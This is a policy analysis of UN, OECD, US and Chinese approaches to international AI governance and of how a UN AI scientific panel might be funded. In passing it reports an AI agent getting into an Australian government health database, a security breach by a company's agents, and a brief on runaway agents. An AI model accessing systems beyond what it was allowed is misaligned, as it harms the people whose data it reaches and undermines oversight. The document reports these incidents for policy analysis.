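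American statements since September have been no more favourable to the UN. On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI. Kratsios warned there that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. President Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Gold's *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026). Both men were rejecting controls on AI, which does not rule out reading a scientific report.

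### China's support and its own organisation

China voted for the Panel's members and urged them to make capacity-building a "core issue", meaning help for countries that lack the skills, data and computing power to use AI. It is also not opposed to international oversight of AI within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). These positions make China look like the more cooperative power. They have required very little of it so far, because neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can demand a model, a test result or an incident report from a Chinese company. Whether China's developers and testing centres provide such evidence when the Panel asks would be a better measure of its commitment.

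China also has its own reasons to prefer the UN. It usually speaks there alongside the Group of 77, whose 134 members are a majority of the General Assembly and an important market for Chinese AI. China's position may still be sincere, but its support is no better evidence that the UN is neutral than American opposition is that the UN is biased.

China has founded a separate body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to establish it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. The founders include Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia. Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the "Global South", a loose term for developing countries. China also promised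 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years.

It isn't clear whether WAICO will support the UN's work or compete with it. The founding agreement commits members to the purposes of the UN Charter, but China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes a push to shape governance outside the UN system. Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative Xi proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Courtesy to his hosts may explain the remark, but Guterres also chose the candidates for the UN Panel, so anyone in Washington who thinks the UN leans towards China can cite it.

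Participants in the Brookings discussion noted that WAICO had no Western members and few African ones, and saw it as more about optics than commitments. It is too new for anyone to judge its work. As a venue for trusted risk assessment, though, it lacks one of the two leading powers, the United States, just as the OECD lacks the other, China.

### What developing countries want

Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 in February, asked for international frameworks that would give developing countries a fair say in how AI is governed, according to the United Nations. People in these countries use AI systems that they had no part in designing, and most of their governments have no seat at the OECD or the G7. Kratsios said in New Delhi that a billion people use the leading American AI platforms and that more than three quarters of them live outside the United States.

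Inclusion would probably change what a forum works on. Before the Global Dialogue, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Brookings reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A body that followed its members' priorities might therefore spend more on training and data centres than on assessing risk.

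Development and safety overlap more than the ranking implies. A health ministry that learns to test a translation tool before buying it gains capacity and makes its patients safer. If the UN Panel helped ministries do that, governments that joined for development would have a reason to care about its findings on risk.

Developing countries also don't form a single camp. Brazil belongs to both WAICO and the OECD's AI partnership. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed up to WAICO three weeks later. Governments like these want American chips and Chinese training without having to choose between the two powers. They are natural supporters of a forum that includes both, and have a strong interest in keeping either from dominating it.

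### Who owns the computing power

The UN Panel reported that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. The other 191 UN members share the remaining 10%. These figures can't include machines that their owners keep secret, but only an enormous undercount would change the overall distribution much.

If every country except the United States agreed on how to test AI agents safely, their agreement would directly cover about a quarter of that computing power. An agreement between only the United States and China would cover nine tenths. Those two countries also have the most capable models and most of the accidents that happen while companies test them. If either country refuses to help a forum, the forum will have less information and its advice will reach fewer of the people who train such models.

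Access to foreign markets is also a source of influence, alongside computing power. American companies want foreign customers, and some have already adjusted their safety documents as European legal deadlines approached. If hospitals in 100 countries asked sellers the same five questions about testing, developers in California would have a commercial reason to answer, whatever the US government thought of the forum that wrote them. A convener without American support is therefore much more useful to buyers of AI than to anyone hoping to influence how companies develop it.

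### A universal forum and a club

Any state can take part in a universal forum such as the UN, while a club such as the OECD admits states that already agree on many issues.

| | UN | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | 193 states, including the United States, China and Russia | Mostly high-income countries; its AI partnership has 46 countries and the European Union, without China or Russia |
| Speed | Over 21 months from agreeing to create the Dialogue to its first meeting | About 11 months from the G7's request to the opening of the Hiroshima framework |
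| Depth | Broad political themes, and scientific reports that governments don't approve | Shared definitions, incident data and detailed questions for companies |
| Trust | Wide support among developing countries; the United States objects | The United States takes part; China has no say |

The comparison of speed is a little unfair, because an online form is easier to organise than a meeting of most of the world's governments. But the difference in depth is real, because countries with similar laws and statistics can agree on what counts as an AI incident without first arguing about whether human rights belong in the definition.

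The OECD sees itself and the UN as complementary. In September 2024 it announced closer cooperation with the office of the UN's technology envoy, centred on regular, evidence-based assessments of AI's risks and opportunities. Each side was to use its networks and meetings to help governments keep up with AI. The OECD has an interest in presenting the relationship this way, because it becomes more important if the UN relies on its data, but the G20's quick adoption of the OECD's AI principles supports its view.

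Borrowing definitions from an organization with limited membership works less well when the subject is contentious. A government may accept a harmless definition it had no part in drafting, but not one that makes its companies look dangerous. The OECD could reduce this problem by inviting experts from outside its membership, including Chinese ones, to help revise its incident categories before the UN relies on them more heavily.

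### What governments agreed on in Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries came to the first Global Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026, along with more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 other organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States calls the forum's creation an overreach but still took part, at working level. Its speaker was Katie Strickland, an adviser in Kratsios's office, who talked about adoption, economic growth and liberty.

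The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia to the UN, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. They saw four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

1. AI could do a great deal for development, if governments weigh the opportunities against the risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
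3. Governments and companies must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, at every stage of an AI system's life.
4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a "distinctive convening platform" for working together.

"Convergence" is the co-chairs' own judgement, since governments didn't negotiate the summary. Few governments, if any, would oppose the first three points in public. The fourth comes from two diplomats who had just spent months running a UN process, and the American government would dispute at least the part about the UN.

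The remaining disagreements were more important. The co-chairs wrote that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance" (quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, 2026). That is, governments disagree about what a shared approach should cover, what should come first and who should run it.

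The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with the ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis as co-chairs. The General Assembly told them to hold consultations in which governments "agree on common understandings" about priority areas for international AI governance. They need governments to accept a text, which makes their task harder than that of the first co-chairs, who could describe a disagreement without resolving it. The common understandings will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027.

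The UN describes the Dialogue as an annual event, but participants in the Brookings discussion observed that its current mandate covers only one more meeting. Governments will have to agree to hold a third, and they would have little reason to if the New York meeting produced a document without substance.

### The least that anyone will accept

Critics of universal forums say that 193 governments can agree only on what the most reluctant of them will tolerate. There is plenty of evidence for this in the Global Dialogue, whose founding resolution grew weaker with each draft. Civil society groups asked the co-chairs to include "red lines", such as bans on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and AI that makes chemical or biological attacks easier, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue on AI*, but none of the four areas of convergence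 contains a ban.

A majority can avoid this problem by voting, but it then loses the governments whose cooperation it needs. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported that a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on AI in late November 2026 by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian uses of AI in development. The United States complained that it favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, objected to it as an attempt to influence the 2027 review before governments had properly discussed the subject. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said their objections were mainly procedural.

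The vote to appoint scientists passed 117 to 2, but nine months later the vote on a political text was close. The full Assembly is due to take up the draft in December, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *尽管西方反对，俄罗斯仍在联合国推动通过一项人工智能决议* (2026). If it passes on similar numbers, many of the countries with advanced AI companies will have opposed a resolution about bringing countries together. Several governments that support the Panel also resisted Russia's attempt to define the UN's role, which shows that the dispute isn't only between Washington and everyone else.

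The criticism is much less convincing about the science. Governments don't approve the UN Panel's reports, so they can't water them down to what every government will accept. The Panel linked chatbots to deaths and wrote a brief about a security breach by an American company's agents, and neither would have survived a line-by-line negotiation. The Dialogue may produce bland statements every year, but that wouldn't weaken the Panel's reports, because the General Assembly in effect separated the findings from the politics.

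Forums limited to friendly governments can disappoint too. The G7 created the Hiroshima process in 2023, but its leaders' declarations at Évian in June 2026 didn't mention it, even though the OECD had launched a new version of the Hiroshima framework a few weeks earlier.

Countries can also raise a low minimum later. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer required them only to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the century. By 1992 they had agreed to end that use almost completely in rich countries by 1996, and every UN member eventually joined. But scientists could measure the chemicals in the air and industry had substitutes to sell, advantages that AI lacks. The precedent supports starting with a modest agreement only if governments can measure compliance.

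Protecting children would be a sensible subject for New York. The co-chairs singled it out in their summary, G7 leaders agreed in June on coordinated measures against AI-generated images of child abuse, and Kratsios named it as an aim of American policy. Governments could agree to report each year how many such images their police and hotlines find and which kinds of system produced them. This would be a small step, but the UN Panel could check a year later which governments had reported. Poorer countries would need help to take part. Zambia abstained in November because nobody had secured the money for developing countries to participate properly in the second Dialogue.

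### A direct channel between Washington and Beijing

Two days after Kratsios's warning to the Security Council, the United States and China announced a channel for handling AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange planned for November. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, noted that the Chinese statement gave few details. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using President Trump's preferred term for AI, while Beijing called them the AI dialogue.

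The agreement shows that the United States is willing to discuss AI risk with the government whose influence at the UN it fears, as long as no third party gains authority over the result. This suggests that it objects much more to a forum that might acquire power than to shared knowledge of what can go wrong.

For an emergency, a direct line between the United States and China is probably better than anything the UN could offer. If an AI agent from one country attacked the other's power grid, officials would need an answer within hours, and they would talk more freely without 191 other governments listening. But those other governments have no access to the line, and AI agents can affect them too. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

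The two arrangements could be connected with little political difficulty. After an incident, Washington and Beijing could agree on a one-page notice describing the type of system, the kind of failure and the fix, and let the OECD or the UN Panel circulate it. Neither government would give up any authority, and a hospital in Lima would learn of the problem before encountering it. Several participants at Brookings doubted that the UN would achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on a specific issue of this sort, and mentioned incidents involving downloadable models as one candidate.

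### Neutral but not accepted

A body can remain neutral after a leading power rejects it, because neutrality depends on how the body treats the parties. If it depended on their approval, any government could destroy it by walking out. The United States announced in January 2026 that it would leave the IPCC, but this didn't make the climate panel any less fair to American industry. A body does lose legitimacy with the government that leaves and with people who trust that government.

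Rejection can still damage the Panel's neutrality later. Members with opposed interests can check each other's bias only if they all take part. If American officials stop commenting, the Panel will hear mostly from governments that want it to study capacity-building and the dominance of a few American companies. American developers might also share less, so that reports rely on older or weaker evidence about their models. The Panel could also err in the other direction, softening a finding about an American company in the hope of winning back the US government.

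Readers could watch for both errors if the Panel added a short annex to each annual report, listing the governments and companies it had asked for evidence and those that had refused. They could then see any gap in the evidence on American models and the reason for it. They could also see any Chinese refusals, which would help them judge how far China supports the Panel in practice.

The Panel's findings can still be used in a country whose government rejects the Panel. Participants in the Brookings discussion noted that California's SB 53, the law on reporting AI safety incidents, draws on the International AI Safety Report. They also said that the report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk appear in Chinese AI law. If they are right, legislators in both rival powers have borrowed from the same international assessment without either government having to endorse a forum.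 This evidence is encouraging but limited, because categories are easier to borrow than findings that hurt domestic companies.

Such use doesn't need the White House's permission. An insurer in Ohio or a legislator in Sacramento can read the UN Panel's brief on runaway agents as easily as an official in Brasília can. But staff at federal agencies may avoid citing a body that their government voted against, even when they think it is correct.

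American policy towards the UN also changes often. The United States left UNESCO in 1984, returned in 2003, left again in 2018, rejoined in 2023, and announced in 2025 that it would leave again. The next president takes office in January 2029, about three weeks before the terms of the Panel's first members end. If the Panel survives its 2027 review, it will have published several annual reports by then, and a new administration could judge the Panel by their accuracy.

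## Paying for assessment and monitoring

The United States couldn't stop the General Assembly from appointing the UN Panel, but it is supposed to pay more than a fifth of the UN's regular budget. A government that loses a vote can still pay late or not at all. A donor that supports the Panel can influence it more gently by offering money only for the subjects it wants studied.

### Dues, gifts and gifts with conditions

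Assessed contributions are membership dues. According to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026), a briefing for American legislators, a country accepts a legal obligation to pay them when it joins. Members agree on each country's share every three years, based mainly on national income. The United States' share of the regular budget is 22%, China's is 20% and Japan's is 6.9%. Voluntary contributions are whatever a government, company or foundation chooses to give. Donors can earmark these for a purpose, such as a report on child safety.

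Dues give a single payer little say over details, because all 193 members settle the budget together. But a large payer can gain leverage by withholding its dues. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a country can lose its vote in the General Assembly once its debt reaches two full years of dues. A country can therefore withhold money for years and keep its vote, as long as its debt stays just below that limit. At the end of September 2026, the United States owed $4.26 billion ($1.31 billion to the regular budget and $2.95 billion for peacekeeping). Two years of its dues at current rates come to roughly $4.3 billion, so it is very near the limit, though the UN's own calculation may differ.

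Late payment also causes problems, because UN managers can't sign a contract in March with money that may arrive in November. China pays in full but months after the deadline. JURIST's *HRW report says UN funding crisis from unpaid dues puts human rights* (2026) attributes the delay largely to a wish for control over UN affairs, though motives are hard to prove.

A voluntary donor can stop giving without breaking any obligation. Staff know this, so they may avoid annoying the donor even if it never asks for anything. Earmarks give a donor more influence. The political scientist Erin Graham argued in *Money and Multilateralism* (2015) that funding rules help determine who governs an international organisation. Member states decide together how to spend shared money, but an earmark is in effect a contract between one donor and the staff.

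Suppose 193 governments vote to divide $2 million evenly among four AI topics, one of which is biological weapons, and a donor then gives $3 million for that topic alone. Biological weapons work now gets $3.5 million of the $5 million total, or 70%. The donor's earmark has changed the governments' allocation without a vote. In *Transforming International Institutions* (2023), Graham traces the UN's reliance on earmarks to rule changes in the 1960s that seemed minor at the time.

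### How earmarks changed the World Health Organization

Devi Sridhar and Ngaire Woods named this problem in *Trojan Multilateralism* (2013), a study of global health funding. Governments appeared to be supporting multilateral bodies while increasingly giving money in forms that let them pursue their own priorities through those bodies. The WHO was a leading example. Dues covered only about a quarter of its 2012–13 budget of almost $4 billion, and most of the rest was earmarked.

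The next budget was about the same size, but the WHO cut the amount for outbreaks and crises from $469 million to $228 million. It set aside about $700 million for eradicating polio, a cause with committed donors such as Rotary and the Gates Foundation. Ebola began spreading in Guinea within weeks of the start of that budget, and the WHO responded slowly. Its director-general, Margaret Chan, said in 2014 that donors' interests drove her budget. The cut was only one cause of the slow response. The WHO also expected to raise money for emergencies as they arose, which takes time once an outbreak has started.

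Earmarks also have advantages. Polio cases have fallen by more than 99% since 1988, and donors would probably have given much less to a general fund whose results they couldn't see. But a body financed this way does well at what donors already care about and has little money left for anything unexpected.

Higher dues make an organisation less exposed to earmarks, but it can still lose a large member's money if that member leaves. Dues covered 16% of the WHO's whole budget in 2020–21. In 2022 its members agreed to raise them to half of the core budget by 2030–31, and they have since approved two increases of 20% each. But the United States left in January 2026, and the WHO had already cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth.

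Funding could easily distort AI assessment in the same way. A foundation worried about extinction might pay for a brief on runaway agents, and a government that wants data centres might pay for one on capacity-building. Both could influence which topics are covered without changing the text. Few donors would think of paying to check medical translations into Tigrinya.

### Four donors and no amounts

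In resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly gave the Panel a secretariat but no new money, so the secretariat must work "within existing resources" and with voluntary donations. The resolution specifically mentions travel support for people from developing countries, and it sets no limit on what one donor may give.

Existing resources didn't cover the work of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its preliminary report thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for money and help in kind. Without them, its secretariat wrote, the Panel "would not have been able to carry out its responsibilities". The report gives no amounts and doesn't separate cash from help in kind, such as a borrowed employee or a free meeting room.

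Tucker and colleagues, the Umeå researchers who questioned the Panel's independence, asked how much the donors gave and what conditions, if any, they attached. They also found it awkward that a panel worried about the concentration of AI in rich countries depends on three rich governments and a fund built on the technology wealth of Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay. Such donors are hard to avoid. Tech Policy Press, which published the criticism, discloses that it has also received grants from the Omidyar Network.

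The amounts matter because they show how much the Panel depends on any one donor. If each of the four gave a quarter, the Panel could lose one and carry on, but if Germany gave 85%, a change of government in Berlin could close the secretariat. The General Assembly asked for "voluntary contributions that are made public", and a list of donors without amounts arguably falls short of that. Publishing the four amounts and any conditions attached to them would resolve this.

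One donor, the Omidyar Network, also has a past link to a co-chair, Maria Ressa. It invested in Rappler, the Philippine news site she co-founded, in 2015 and gave its stake to Rappler's managers in 2018. Nothing suggests that this affected the Panel's report, and the investment ended eight years before Ressa joined the Panel. But it is better for readers to learn of the link from the Panel, next to the donor's name, than from a hostile journalist.

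Two staff members of ODET, the UN's digital office, handle fundraising and logistics for the Panel, so the scientists don't have to ask for money. However, ODET has its own programmes to finance, amid the competition for donations that Oweke described for the Council on Foreign Relations. A government might give to the Panel partly to stay on good terms with ODET, or ODET might steer a donor towards another project. Holding the Panel's money in a separate account, with its own published financial statements, would reduce both risks.

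The OECD also has mixed funding. Its members pay dues that depend largely on the size of their economies, with the United States paying the most, and governments and foundations add voluntary money, often for particular projects. The OECD says its expert group is developing the AI incident monitor with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, but it doesn't give the amount on its method page.

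Foundations are a reasonable source of money for starting a new tool, because they can take a risk that a committee of governments would debate for years. They are less suitable for funding it indefinitely, because their priorities change and an incident record loses much of its value if it is no longer updated.

### A host that is short of cash

The UN was cutting its staff as the Panel started work. The 2026 regular budget is $3.45 billion, $270 million less than the year before. IISD's *UN’s USD 3.45 billion budget for 2026 reflects deep cuts* says it largely follows a proposal to cut almost 19% of posts. By October the Secretariat had lost 3,116 posts, according to Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026). Guterres proposed a budget of about $3.3 billion for 2027, which would abolish or downgrade some senior posts.

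The UN can approve a budget before it has the money. Catherine Pollard, the UN's head of management, told governments in 2026 that cash for the regular budget would run out in mid-August, according to the United Nations. On 1 July, the day the Panel published its preliminary report, the UN's finance chief, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said there was no cash "beyond August". He planned to save September's meeting of world leaders by "scrounging around and stopping other payments", as The Hitavada's *‘UN risks going broke by Aug end’* (2026) reported. Two weeks later, 73 of the UN's 193 members had still not paid their full dues for the year.

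A UN rule had made the shortage worse. If the General Assembly approved $100, but members paid only $80 and the UN spent it all, the UN owed its members the other $20, which it had never received. The Assembly changed this rule on 30 June, according to Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026).

In September the United States paid $725 million towards the regular budget. Members' unpaid dues still stood at $1.46 billion in October, down from $1.87 billion a year earlier. The New Indian Express' *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (2026) quotes an Indian diplomat as saying that a single member owed over 90% of the unpaid dues. The diplomat didn't name the United States, but no other country owes close to that much.

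In February, when Guterres presented the 40 candidates, a South African journalist asked how "a system that has no money" would support them. Guterres answered that there would be "a lot of possibilities of finding funding" (*Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*). The Panel did find some funding, but each time a UN office loses a post, the Panel's existing resources shrink and it depends more on its donors.

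The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Financing the United Nations* (2026) describes a UN-wide move from collective support for shared institutions towards "fragmented, conditional, and donor-driven" funding, while governments keep giving the UN more to do. Governments added to this problem when they created a panel and told the Secretary-General to find the resources for it.

### Reading research is cheaper than testing models

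A convener's costs depend mostly on its tasks. Reviewing published research is fairly cheap because most of the people who do it are unpaid. Testing AI models costs more because it requires a great deal of computing power and engineers whom AI companies also want to hire.

| Body | Main work | Budget | What to bear in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Reviewing climate research | Spent 6.9 million Swiss francs in 2025 and expects to need 9.8 million in 2027 | Authors are unpaid, and governments bear some costs directly |
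| International Panel on Social Progress | Reviewing social science | €1.5 million a year, rising to €2.5 million, for 2024–27 | A funding plan, so actual spending may differ |
| UK AI Security Institute | Testing AI models and researching safeguards | £66 million in 2025–26, then £60 million a year until 2029–30 | Includes research and grants to outsiders |

Britain's AI Security Institute will cost about $80 million a year, roughly nine times what the IPCC spent in 2025, at $1.33 to the pound and $1.25 to the Swiss franc. The institute's figures come from DSIT, the British technology ministry, which also reports that the institute has more than 100 technical staff and has tested over 30 models. Dividing the budget by the number of models would give a misleading cost per model, because the institute also does its own research and has more than £15 million in grant funding for others.

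The International Panel on Social Progress is a group of academics who review research on how societies could improve. According to its *Partnership and funding*, the panel seeks money from universities, foundations, international organisations and philanthropists so that no single funder can interfere. It promises every funder audited accounts and offers to display funders' logos on its website and sponsored publications. An AI panel should publish its audited accounts but not display funders' logos, because an AI safety report with a developer's logo would be hard to take seriously.

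Even an inexpensive body like the IPCC can run short of money. It is funded by voluntary contributions and spends most of its money on helping people from developing countries and former communist economies attend meetings. In 2025 it received 3.8 million francs, little more than half of what it spent. The IPCC (2026) calculated that if contributions stayed at that level and spending went ahead as planned, its cash would run out by the end of 2028, before it had finished its current set of reports.

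The IPCC could survive on its 2025 income by holding every meeting online and not translating or printing its new reports. But this would most hurt the countries whose participation makes the process legitimate. A delegate can't really take part when following a dispute over wording in a third language, on a poor internet connection, at two in the morning.

The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, is less alarmed. He told Inside Climate News (*Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*) that he has no "existential angst" about the money and that the panel should be able to afford its planned reports except in some of the worst cases. But by June the IPCC had received only 19% of its approved budget for 2026, according to PINA, a Pacific news agency.

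### A budget for one year

An international body that reviewed AI research and tracked incidents, without testing any models, could run on less than $5 million a year. This rough estimate assumes that each staff member costs $180,000 a year, including benefits and office space, and that the body covers travel for its 40 experts but does not pay them.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
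| Staff for the expert panel | 9 people | $1.62 million |
| Research assistants | 10 people at $60,000 | $0.60 million |
| Meetings | 40 experts, two trips each at $5,000 a trip | $0.40 million |
| Outside review and translation | 20 reviewers at $2,000, and 160 pages in five languages at $250 a page | $0.24 million |
| Staff for incident tracking | 6 people | $1.08 million |
| News data and AI models | $100,000 for news and $20,000 for models | $0.12 million |
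| Administration | 13% of the above, the UN's usual charge on donated money | $0.53 million |
| **Total without testing** | | **$4.59 million** |

The 160 pages allow for a 60-page annual report and five 20-page briefs. The panel's part of the budget, including its share of administration, is $3.2 million. That is a little more than the International Panel on Social Progress plans to spend at its peak, about $2.9 million at $1.15 to the euro.

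Software accounts for very little of the cost of tracking incidents. The OECD's monitor examines about 1,000 events a day. If each event has ten articles of 2,000 tokens (the pieces of words that language models process), the articles would total 7.3 billion tokens a year. Processing them all would cost about $18,000 at $2.50 per million tokens, the price OpenAI charged for GPT-4o input from August 2024.

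Staff cost much more. At ten new entries a day, spending an hour on each would take 3,650 hours a year, or slightly more than two full-time jobs. The budget covers six people because staff also have to maintain the software and follow up on reports, for example by calling the Paris police about a new scam. Human checks would probably catch most of the duplicates and speeches that the OECD's monitor now records as hazards, and would cost less than half a million dollars.

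The OECD's AI partnership already asks new members for €20,000 a year. If all 46 of its countries paid that amount, they would raise €920,000, or about $1.06 million, which would cover most of the $1.36 million that incident tracking costs in this budget, including administration.

Testing would make the budget much larger. Suppose the body hired 30 technical staff at $300,000 each, because it had to compete with AI companies for them, and spent $5 million on computing and $2 million on secure offices, lawyers and insurance. Testing would then cost $16 million, or $18.08 million with the administration charge. The whole budget would rise from $4.59 million to $22.67 million, almost five times as much, and testing would take up 80% of it.

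Even that may be too low. Britain's institute will spend up to $800,000 a year for each member of its technical staff, including research, grants and all other costs. At that rate, 30 people would cost $24 million, bringing the total to nearly $32 million. Raising the cost of the other 15 staff members by half would add only $1.5 million. Whether a proposed AI body is affordable therefore depends largely on whether it will test models.

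A body could also buy tests instead of building a laboratory. If a $16 million laboratory tested ten models a year, each test would cost $1.6 million. Buying three evaluations a year at that price from existing national institutes would bring the total to about $10 million. Institutes in countries without a leading developer, such as Singapore or Kenya, would be the best choice where they have the skills, and two institutes could test the same model to check whether their results agree. The body would still need the developer's consent to test any model that isn't public.

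### Five ways to pay

In a pooled fund, donors pay into one account and the body decides how to spend the money. Tucker and colleagues recommended a pooled or protected fund so that nobody could trace a particular output to one government's money. The objection is that donors like to show voters what they funded, and may give less when they can't. A large donor can also still threaten to leave. The IPCC's pooled fund shrank by roughly 30% in recent years, partly because American funding stopped. Pooling therefore helps limit earmarking but does very little about funding shortages.

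The IPCC has asked its members for multi-year pledges, which let a body offer staff contracts longer than a few months. But most parliaments approve spending one year at a time, and a new government can drop its predecessor's promise. Pledges are still worth having, because a minister who breaks one has to explain why. National institutes face the same risks in principle, but Britain has published a budget for its own institute up to 2029–30. No government appears to have promised the UN Panel anything comparable.

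A cap on each donor's share would stop one government or foundation from dominating, but it could also leave the body with less money. If one donor offers $2 million and three others offer $500,000 each, the total is $3.5 million. If nobody may provide more than a quarter of the total, the large donor can give only $500,000, and the body has $2 million. With four donors, a 25% cap works only if they all give the same amount. The UN Panel has four donors, so it needs more before a cap makes sense. In the meantime, it could put any amount above the cap into a reserve to pay for an orderly search for new money if the large donor left.

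A levy on AI developers would make the companies that create the risks pay for assessing them. Ten developers sharing the full $22.67 million would each pay less than $2.3 million, a small sum for such companies. A levy is also much safer than a gift, because a company can't withdraw it when it dislikes a report. The European Medicines Agency, which has strict rules on conflicts of interest, gets about nine tenths of its income from fees that drug companies have to pay.

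But neither the UN nor the OECD can tax anyone, so national governments would have to collect the levy and pass it on. The United States, where most of the leading developers are, is unlikely to do so for the UN. The European Union's experience shows that a levy is possible and that companies will fight it. The EU charges very large online platforms for the cost of supervising them, and the European Commission sets each year's fees after estimating the staff and other spending it will need. Meta and TikTok challenged their fees, and in September 2025 an EU court ruled that the Commission had used the wrong legal procedure to set the method for calculating them. The fee also depends partly on profit, so a platform that makes a loss can pay nothing. Several leading AI developers have lost money for years, so a levy on them would need a different basis, such as revenue or computing power.

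Assessed dues are the fairest way to pay for a body that serves every country. The $4.59 million budget equals 0.13% of the UN's regular budget. The United States would owe about $1 million of it, China about $900,000, and the poorest members, which each pay 0.001%, $46 each. If one country refused to pay, the body would lose at most 22% of its money. If it relied on donations, losing one large donor might remove most of its money.

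Moving the Panel onto the UN's regular budget would make it depend on the part of the UN's finances that keeps running out of cash. It would also make the Panel's funding part of the yearly budget negotiations, where a government annoyed by a brief could propose cutting the staff who worked on it. The United States would probably oppose the change, since it objects to the Panel's existence.

A mixture of funding sources looks most practical. Dues could cover the Panel's nine support staff and administration, at $1.83 million a year, so that it could always produce a report. A pooled fund with published contribution amounts could pay for meetings, research assistants and translation. AI companies shouldn't contribute to the fund voluntarily, even though the resolution allows it, because a panel needs far too little money to justify the suspicion their contributions would raise. The incident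 monitor can stay with the OECD, whose members already pay for part of its work, and testing can stay with national institutes.

### The decision due after September 2027

The resolution lets the General Assembly reconsider the Panel's mandate in the session that opens in September 2027. The mandate has no expiry date, so the Panel would probably continue if governments failed to agree. But a donor deciding in early 2027 whether to fund three years of staff can't be sure of that, and good candidates may hesitate to leave a permanent job for a secretariat that could close.

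The same session is the best opportunity to fix the Panel's finances. The General Assembly adopts the UN's budget one year at a time, usually in late December. If governments dropped the words "within existing resources" that autumn, the Panel's core staff could be part of the budget for 2028. The Assembly's budget committee would first need a cost estimate from the Secretary-General, so the figures have to be ready before the political talks begin.

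That will be a job for Guterres's successor, who takes office in January 2027. According to the Center on International Cooperation, only governments can change the balance between dues and donations or make members pay on time. The Secretary-General alone can decide which functions to protect from cuts, refuse money whose conditions would stop the UN from doing what governments agreed, and set stricter rules for donations to some parts of the UN than to others. A scientific panel is an obvious place for the strictest rules.

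Before then, Germany, Japan and Spain could publish what they gave and pledge the same amount each year until February 2029, when the first members' terms end. The pledges would lapse if the General Assembly closed the Panel, but they would let the secretariat hire people in 2027 without waiting for the vote.
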